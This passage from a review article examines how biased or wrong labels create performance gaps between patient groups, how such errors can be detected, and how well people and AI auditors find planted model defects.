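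For each combination, they then relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all twenty against the original labels. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to recognise, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was one of the X-ray collections, where mislabelling women also significantly reduced accuracy for men. The researchers believe the models had learned separate rules for the two sexes, which left fewer examples for learning the rule for men.

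The results fit the theory, but they don't establish 0.9 as a general threshold. The combinations above 0.9 all use chest X-rays, while those below it all use skin or retinal images, so the diseases and collection sizes also differ. In the smallest collection, the retinal photographs, accuracy rose after the mislabelling, though not significantly.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the dataset the same and changing only how well it reveals the group. They did this by adding or removing features correlated with group membership. They also flipped different shares of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and, in other runs, removed members of that group from the training data. Across seven datasets with unaltered test labels, the combination of wrong labels and features that reveal the group did far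 more harm than a shortage of examples.

### Breast density and scanner manufacturers

The size of the mislabelled group matters too, as Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They used 192,090 mammograms, which radiologists had graded from A (mostly fatty tissue) to D (mostly dense). Their model had to separate grades A and B from grades C and D.

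The groups were the manufacturers of the imaging systems. Hologic accounted for 89.0% of the images, GE for 8.3% and Fujifilm for 2.7%. A network could identify the manufacturer perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. As a control, the researchers divided the images at random into three equal pseudo-groups, which a network could not tell apart (AUC 0.50).

They then introduced errors in one group at a time by changing the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of its patients with grade C. They chose grade C because a radiologist is more likely to confuse B with C than A with D. After training, they set the model's cut-off so that it classified 10% of the "not dense" validation images as "dense". They did this once with correct validation labels and once with validation labels that contained the same kind of error as the training labels.

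The table gives the true positive rate, or the model's sensitivity to dense images, measured against correct test labels:

| Group with wrong labels | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| GE | Correct | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| Hologic | Correct | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Fujifilm | Wrong | 0.728 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
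| GE | Wrong | 0.931 | 0.726 | 0.901 |
| Hologic | Wrong | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 |

When the validation labels were correct, wrong labels in a small, recognisable group opened a large gap in true positive rate between that group and the others, whose rates hardly changed. Wrong labels in a pseudo-group changed the rate by less than 0.01 in all three pseudo-groups. When the validation labels were also wrong, the rate fell to about 0.83 in all three pseudo-groups, so there was still no gap between them.

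The false positive rate, the share of non-dense images classified as dense, fell along with the true positive rate. When the Fujifilm images had the wrong labels, their false positive rate fell from 0.069 to 0.013. That both rates fell suggests that the cut-off had become too high for Fujifilm images, as it was for the Stanford patients with edema. The model may still have scored dense Fujifilm images higher than non-dense ones. If so, a separate cut-off for Fujifilm, set on correct labels, would recover much of the loss.

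The lowest true positive rate in the table, 0.518 for Hologic, results almost entirely from setting the cut-off with wrong validation labels. The planted errors make up about 19% of the images recorded as "not dense". If only 10% of the images with that label may score above the cut-off, about half of the mislabelled dense ones must fall below it. The researchers picked the mislabelled patients at random, so the model cannot distinguish them from other grade C patients and misses about half of those too. Even with the same uncorrected training labels, fixing the validation labels and resetting the cut-off raises the true positive rate to 0.898.

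### Signs of label bias in the learned features

Stanley and colleagues also recorded the activations of the layer before the output for every test image, then computed their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. In the model trained on correct labels, the images lined up along this direction in the order A, B, C, D, although the model had learned only two classes.

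Wrong labels in the Fujifilm or GE images moved that manufacturer's dense images towards the non-dense ones and left the other manufacturers' images roughly in place. When the wrong labels were in the Hologic images or in a pseudo-group, the dense images of every group moved.

The researchers could see these shifts by comparing the model with one trained on correct labels, which a hospital with unreliable labels does not have. The hospital could compare groups within its own model and see that dense Fujifilm images lie closer to the boundary than dense Hologic images. But manufacturers' images can also differ for other reasons. Even with correct labels, the false positive rate was 0.170 for GE and 0.069 for Fujifilm. The comparison would also fail when the wrong labels affect the majority or an unrecognisable group, because all the groups would shift together.

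Jones and colleagues also inspected features by freezing each trained disease model and retraining only its final layer to predict the patient's group. Among models trained on the wrong labels, those whose images contained more information about the group also had more of it in their features. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant association of this kind. This evidence, too, comes from comparing many models trained on wrong labels with many trained on the original ones.

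A single measurement of the distance between two groups' features is hard to interpret. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline faces in photographs by classifying each pixel as face or background, and shrank the labelled outlines for some of the women. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 0 to 100%, the distance between the average features of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. Because the distance was already 7.5 without any planted errors, an investigator who measured a distance of 12 in a new dataset could not tell whether it came from wrong labels or from visible differences between the sexes. At best, the features suggest which group's labels to check first.

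### Random and biased errors in tabular data

Tables often include the group as a column, so a model can easily identify it. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared random and biased label errors in *Fault Lines*, a benchmark published in the Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment, using 15 tabular datasets and 22 kinds of model. For random errors, they flipped up to half of all labels. For biased errors, they flipped 30% of the labels within one subgroup, such as people in poverty, mostly in one direction. This changed only about 7% of a dataset's labels.

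Many models remained fairly accurate when the label errors were random. The average accuracy of CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, was 85.1% with the original labels and 83.6% when 30% to 40% were wrong. Its AUC fell further, from 0.840 to 0.788. The researchers report no significant loss of accuracy with up to 40% random errors, but their test averages over very different datasets, and even a loss of nearly 6 points did not count as significant.

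Biased errors did more harm than the same number of random errors. They lowered the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average. Random errors did about as much damage only when they affected 30% to 40% of the labels.

The biased errors were concentrated in one group and went mostly in one direction, while the random errors went both ways, so the comparison does not separate the effects of concentration and direction. Flipping the same number of labels in the same direction across all groups would show how much the concentration matters. The pseudo-groups in the mammogram study are a control of this kind. One-sided errors spread over patients who could not be recognised as a group did little harm in that study, as long as the validation labels were correct.

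Overall performance often did not reveal a gap between groups. In data on unemployment, accuracy stayed at about 97% after the biased label errors were introduced, while the difference in true positive rates between racial groups reached 0.79 for logistic regression. Only about one person in 30 in this dataset is unemployed, so a model that predicts "employed" for everybody would also be about 97% accurate. In data on hospital deaths, by contrast, AUC dropped sharply and the gaps between groups changed little. Jackson and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of labels from each sensitive subgroup and reporting several fairness measures alongside performance.

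### Wrong labels in the test data

In these experiments, the researchers could measure the true performance gap because they knew the correct labels. In practice, the same doctors or software often label both the training and the test data, and wrong test labels can hide a real gap or make one appear where none exists.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 sick patients, and the labels for group A are correct:

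| | Group A | Group B, true labels | Group B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | 90 of 100 detected (90%) | 63 of 100 detected (63%) | 63 of 70 detected (90%) |
| Invented gap | 90 of 100 detected (90%) | 90 of 100 detected (90%) | 92 of 120 detected (77%) |

In the first row, doctors recorded 30 of the sick patients in group B as healthy, and the model misses the same 30. This is likely if it learned from those doctors' diagnoses. These patients aren't counted as sick, so a gap of 27 points disappears. In the second row, clerks entered 20 healthy patients in group B as sick. The model correctly calls 18 of them healthy, but each of the 18 counts as a missed case, which creates a gap of 13 points.

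Real labels can have this effect too. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast MRI scans on which both radiologists and a computer program had outlined the tumours. They trained a model on the radiologists' outlines, with 349 patients from each of three age groups, and scored how well its outlines overlapped each set on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the oldest and youngest patients was 0.040 against the radiologists' outlines and 0.056 against the program's, so a hospital with only the program's outlines would have overestimated the gap by 40%. When they trained a model on the program's outlines instead, the gap against the radiologists' outlines grew to 0.066. These figures are rough, because each group's average has a standard error of about 0.01.

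The learned features hardly separated the age groups, so this model may not have needed to recognise age. The program's errors may instead depend on something visible that is more common in younger patients, whose tumours were 66% larger on average. Wrong labels don't explain the whole gap, since a gap of 0.040 remained when the radiologists' outlines were used for both training and testing.

Wrong test labels can make a worsening model appear to improve. In the face experiment, Parikh and colleagues raised the share of women with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%. The gap between men and women narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the recorded outlines, but widened from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones. The model had presumably learned to draw women's faces too small, which brought its outlines closer to the wrong test labels.

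### Why the diagnosis needs independent labels

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) argue in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that label bias cannot be observed in ordinary records. A real difference between groups and a difference in labelling can produce identical records, as in the earlier example of hard cases. They recommend methods for finding the cause of a gap, including adding training data to see which group benefits, changing the balance of groups, and estimating how much uncertainty no model could remove. They note that all of these "rely on the correctness of the observed labels".

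The argument also applies to loss attribution, subgroup discovery and most decompositions of a gap, all of which calculate errors from recorded labels. Ordinary feature attribution does not use the test labels, but the model it explains learned from the training labels. Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025), in *Medicine After Death*, demonstrate this on COMPAS, a US dataset about reoffending with two sets of labels, one known to be heavily biased. The same kinds of model relied on different features depending on which labels they had learned from. Someone with only the biased labels could mistake the features their model relied on for the real causes of reoffending.

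One partial solution is to look for labels that contradict one another. Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to outlines and measured the pixels with suspect labels as a share of the area that either the label or the model marked as face. For men, this share stayed around 3%. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no planted errors to 9.3% when a quarter of the women's outlines were wrong and 15.0% when half were. When all of them were wrong, the signal weakened because the model had no correctly outlined women to learn from. The method detects inconsistent labels, so it can miss errors that follow a consistent rule.

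It also flagged a problem in skin lesion images before the researchers had introduced any errors. The rate of suspicious pixels was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin, and the researchers could not say how much of the difference came from harder images and how much from the annotators' style. Methods for finding single mislabelled examples have similar trouble with medical images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) found almost 90% of the flipped labels among handwritten digits, but wrong and correct labels were much harder to tell apart in chest X-rays. The flips also depended on the class instead of the patient's group.

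Relabelling a random sample from each group is a way to compare label error rates without relying on the model. Suppose a hospital has experts reread 200 X-rays recorded as healthy from each of two groups, without telling them the patient's group. If they find 20 wrong labels in one group and 6 in the other, the error rates differ by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4. So 400 readings can be enough to detect a serious bias, but detecting a smaller one would take more. The sample has to be random because checking only the cases the model flags as suspicious would miss errors it has learned to reproduce.

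The experts may make the same mistakes as the original doctors, so an independent test is better where one exists. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of skin-disease classifiers in which further training on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses strongly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours. Part of that reduction may have come from the extra images rather than the better labels. Also, if doctors are slower to suspect cancer in one group, they will take fewer biopsies from it, and the confirmed diagnoses will leave out some of the patients whom the original labels missed.

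Researchers can sometimes check labels against a different outcome. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial program that predicted patients' need for care from their past health-care costs. Costs understate the needs of people with poor access to care, and comparing costs with other measures of health can reveal the bias.

Having several people label each image is easier to arrange. If they disagree more often about one group, that group's labels are less reliable. But agreement is weaker evidence that labels are correct, because annotators with the same training may all miss the same disease in the same patients.

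## Tests of whether people can find the defect

Someone has to suspect the labels before a hospital pays experts to reread X-rays, and that suspicion may start with a person reading an explanation. Most of the experiments with planted defects scored the explanations by computer instead of showing them to people. Three studies showed explanations to people, and their results differ on how much the explanations help.

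### Quality testers for a dog-breed model

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants reported some experience with machine learning. Each question showed photographs of four dogs, the model's predicted breed for each, and saliency maps from one of three methods. Participants rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and chose a reason for the rating.

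One of the models was normal. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a waterfall for Saint Bernards. A third had learned from random labels. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with the artefact | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

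(One figure in the last row may be wrong. The researchers give a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad, which is impossible with a median of 2.)

Participants clearly rejected the model trained on random labels, but most said they did so because of its predictions. With ten breeds, such a model is right about one time in ten, so it would get at least three of the four dogs wrong in about 95% of questions. Anyone who can tell the breeds apart would notice this without a map. The condition therefore provides little evidence about ordinary label errors. When the same researchers flipped 10% of the labels in their bird and dog data, the classifier was still right 88% of the time, and a tester who saw four of its predictions would often have seen no mistake.

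The artefact is a better test of the maps because participants saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so the predictions were presumably mostly right. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. With the gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the defective model's median rating was two points lower than the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues still describe the participants as uncertain, since some recommended the defective model. With integrated gradients, the defective model's mean rating was slightly higher than the normal model's (3.05 against 2.81).

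The study had no group that saw only photographs and predictions. A participant who noticed that every beagle stood in front of a canyon could have become suspicious without looking at a map. The researchers also point out that people may rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

### Warned and unwarned participants

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a group without explanations. It also tested the effect of a warning, by telling some of its 200 participants about possible artefacts and leaving the others uninformed. The participants included 30 machine learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. They again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5:

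| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Defective model, not warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helped unwarned participants conclusively reject the defective model, and that only concept activation helped warned participants.

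The explanations did make unwarned participants more cautious. Each kind of explanation lowered their median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark all three results as statistically significant. Some of this caution may have been general distrust, because the influential training examples lowered the median rating of the normal model just as much.

Participants' ratings of the normal and defective models differed by one point with both SmoothGrad and concept activation, whether or not participants were warned. Concept activation reached a rating of 2 only because warned participants who used it were also harsher on the normal model. Its advantage over SmoothGrad is therefore less clear than the conclusion suggests.

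Concept activation probably suits a reader who has been warned of a possible artefact, because each score is labelled with a concept and the reader can look up the score for that artefact.

Warning participants did not help when they saw only predictions and no explanations. They gave the defective model a median rating of 4 and the normal one a median of 3.

### A missing-values bug in census data

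Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, got a more encouraging result with a fault in tabular data. (This is not the Chen who worked on loss attribution.) The fault came from an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, who gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from US census data. For 10% of the people who earned over $50,000, Kaur and colleagues had replaced the true age with the average, 38, as software often does with missing values. The data scientists could explore the model with SHAP and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly. Four of the 11 mentioned the missing values, but with so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%.

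Chen and colleagues recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each group of 20 one of four kinds of information. For each question, participants saw plots from a different income model and judged whether the model had a bug. Each plot showed one column, such as age, with the scores of 1,000 people. Participants answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

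Before the test with people, the researchers had trained simulated users, which are neural networks that answer the same question from the same information:

1. Draw a sample of the census data, insert the fault with a probability of one half, and train an income model.
2. Choose $S$ people from the sample and collect each person's data $x_j$, the model's prediction $f(x_j)$ and the explanation $E_j$.
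3. Train the simulated user on many such sets to say whether the fault is present.
4. Measure its accuracy on 250 new sets.

The simulated user computes

$$\hat u = \rho\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{S} \phi\big(x_j, f(x_j), E_j\big)\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a network that turns one person's information into a list of numbers. The lists are added up, so the order of the people makes no difference. A second network, $\rho$, turns the total into a probability that the fault is present. If the simulated user can't learn the task, the information probably isn't there for people to find either.

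| Information | Simulated user, 1 person per set | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63% | 84% | 99.8% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 65% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 58% | 57% | 58% | 67% | 41% |

A single SHAP explanation was only slightly better than a coin toss at revealing the fault. The fault became obvious across explanations for 100 or more people, so the researchers showed participants plots covering 1,000.

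People did much worse than the simulated users, but the methods ranked in roughly the same order. People did better with either SHAP or the additive model than with either LIME or the predictions, and these differences were statistically significant.

Scores in the SHAP group averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, whereas pure guessing on 15 questions would give a standard deviation of about 13. Some participants had evidently learned to recognise the fault and others had not. If those who recognised it always answered correctly and the rest guessed, an average of 67% would mean that about a third recognised it, a proportion similar to the four out of 11 data scientists.

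Participants who saw only the predictions did worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, with a 95% interval of 35.5% to 45.9%. They may have picked up a false rule during practice, or the test questions may have been unbalanced. SHAP's lead of 27 points over predictions alone therefore exaggerates its benefit, and its lead of 17 points over guessing is a fairer measure.

The fault may also have been larger than in the original study. Chen and colleagues found that replacing 30% of the high earners' ages reproduced the earlier plots much better than replacing 10%. With 10%, the simulated user's accuracy fell to 82% with SHAP and 75% with the additive model.

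No method was best for every question. In another experiment, participants had to say whether a model would predict a higher price for a piece of furniture if the piece were longer. Participants who saw LIME explanations were right 69% of the time, and those who saw SHAP explanations were right 41% of the time.

The simulated users also help to explain the dog-breed results. When Chen and colleagues recreated the model trained on random labels, a simulated user that saw the model's predictions detected the problem more than 95% of the time. One that saw saliency maps instead was right only 50% to 65% of the time, which suggests that the human testers who ignored the maps had used the better evidence. Chen and colleagues could not recreate the artefact model because the code was unavailable.

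### Why the table was easier than the photographs

When a plot labelled "Age" shows something strange at 38, the reader knows which column to check, but a saliency map shows only a bright patch. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tries to address this by dividing each image into meaningful segments and recording the average saliency of each segment in a table. In its experiments, the tables revealed shortcuts that affected only a small fraction of the images.

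The questions differed too. "Is there a bug?" has a right answer, while "Is this model ready for sale?" also depends on how much the tester cares about accuracy. A tester might notice that the model relies on backgrounds and still recommend it because all its predictions were right. Another might reject it for a reason unrelated to the defect. So the rating alone doesn't show whether a tester found the defect.

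The census participants also saw 1,000 explanations at a time, compared with four, and had practised on examples of the fault they had to find. A hospital looking for an unknown fault has no such examples. Since all these conditions changed together, we can't tell from the studies which mattered most. One could find out by giving the dog-breed testers practice questions and asking them whether the model uses the background.

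Only the study with 11 data scientists required people to name the fault without a prompt, which is closest to the real job. The Mechanical Turk workers knew nothing about how the census data had been prepared. A data engineer might recognise 38 as the average age and remember that the software fills in blanks with the average, but seven of the 11 data scientists did not mention the missing values.

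None of these tests asked participants to explain a performance gap. They judged one model at a time, so the tests measured whether people can spot a dependence or a fault. It is harder to tell whether it caused a difference in performance between two hospitals, and people would need to see data from both.

### Confirmation bias

People tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Explanations leave plenty of room for this. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), there is no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values mean. The paper cites a data scientist whose stakeholders were puzzled by the importance of some features. He reassured them that models use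 "a lot of complex math" and do not approach data as people do. He may have been right, but he could have given the same answer about any score, and a strange score can also be the first sign of a faulty column.

The opposite mistake is to see a suspicion confirmed when it is wrong. In the planted-tag experiments, maps often highlighted the tag even for models that did not use it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on a tag, and that maps highlight the tag for 90% of models that use it and 70% of models that don't. A highlighted tag should then raise the investigator's estimate only to

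$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 56\%$$

Someone who expected to see the tag may well treat the same map as proof.

Even a short description of a score can influence how people interpret it. In a pilot for the furniture experiment, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Many wrongly took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, and they kept to that rule instead of learning from the feedback. The researchers shortened the instructions for the main study.

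Some warned participants gave the normal dog-breed model lower ratings, which could reflect confirmation bias or ordinary caution. A study could measure the bias directly by warning people about an artefact that the model does not use, showing them maps of images that contain it, and counting how many report that the model relies on it.

### AI systems in place of the human reader

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* uses an AI agent to search for cues that an image model may rely on. The agent also checks its own conclusions. A language model writes descriptions of images with and without the suspected cue, an image generator draws them, and the agent compares the image model's scores. For example, the agent first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. The check showed that images of children playing with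 the bears scored highest, which gave the agent a better hypothesis.

The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted dependence, and its performance improved as it revised its conclusions. It also found that YOLOv8, a program that locates objects in pictures, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Pedestrians do use crosswalks, so the training pictures may not be at fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) likewise notes that when automatic searches find unusual behaviour in medical models, the behaviour may be clinically valid but rare, and telling it apart from a shortcut often takes an expert.

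Experts may find this harder with newer image models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people who had to predict where a model's internal features would respond in a new image, or describe what the features represent. They did consistently worse with features from four large general-purpose models than with those from conventionally trained models of the same size. People who misread a feature are unlikely to recognise it as an artefact, though the study did not test whether they could find a defect.

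*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested a current language model, GPT-6 Astra, on clinical prediction models. Liu and Yang trained eight models on stroke patients' records and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added a sudden step at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could choose any inputs and get the model's predictions for them, but it had no access to explanations or patient records, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

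The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, missing the same one three times. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. The script had a search procedure and a list of known risk factors, which the language model didn't have. But the required reply format named the same three kinds of flaw, which indicated roughly what to look for.

It also reported many other problems. Across the 96 audits, it made 1,089 reports that a program could check, about 11 per audit, and 60% failed the check the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described real steps that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital would need to check each report, which is quick when a program can do it.

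Liu and Yang planted the flaws in the models' output, so their study does not show whether GPT-6 Astra could trace a flaw back to the data. If a model predicts too low a risk for drowsy patients over 75, someone still has to find out whether those patients' outcomes were recorded wrongly or the data included too few such patients.

Other studies give the language model the data itself. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (2026) planted wrong brand names in a set of 500 Amazon product listings. The language model reached an F1 score of 0.833, compared with 0.721 for a simple rule, because it could use background knowledge of which brands make which products. On another task, deciding whether two listings describe the same product, the rule did as well as the model (0.950 against 0.948). The model gave almost identical answers when the researchers repeated the questions, but that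 doesn't show the answers were correct.

The defects that an AI auditor misses in real data are as hard to count as those that human reviewers miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested language models on 12 confirmed defects in a benchmark for AI agents, such as unsolvable tasks and scoring rules that rejected correct answers. The benchmark's audits had found all 12, so the test could not include any defect that the audits had overlooked.

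*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) tested the fault most like those behind a performance gap between two periods. In a table of hotel bookings, the researchers added 10 to the number of days ahead that each guest had booked, but only for 2016. None of the four language models tested found the error. They rarely looked at how columns related to one another, and a shift of 10 days is hard to see without comparing the years. The models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the test is worth repeating.
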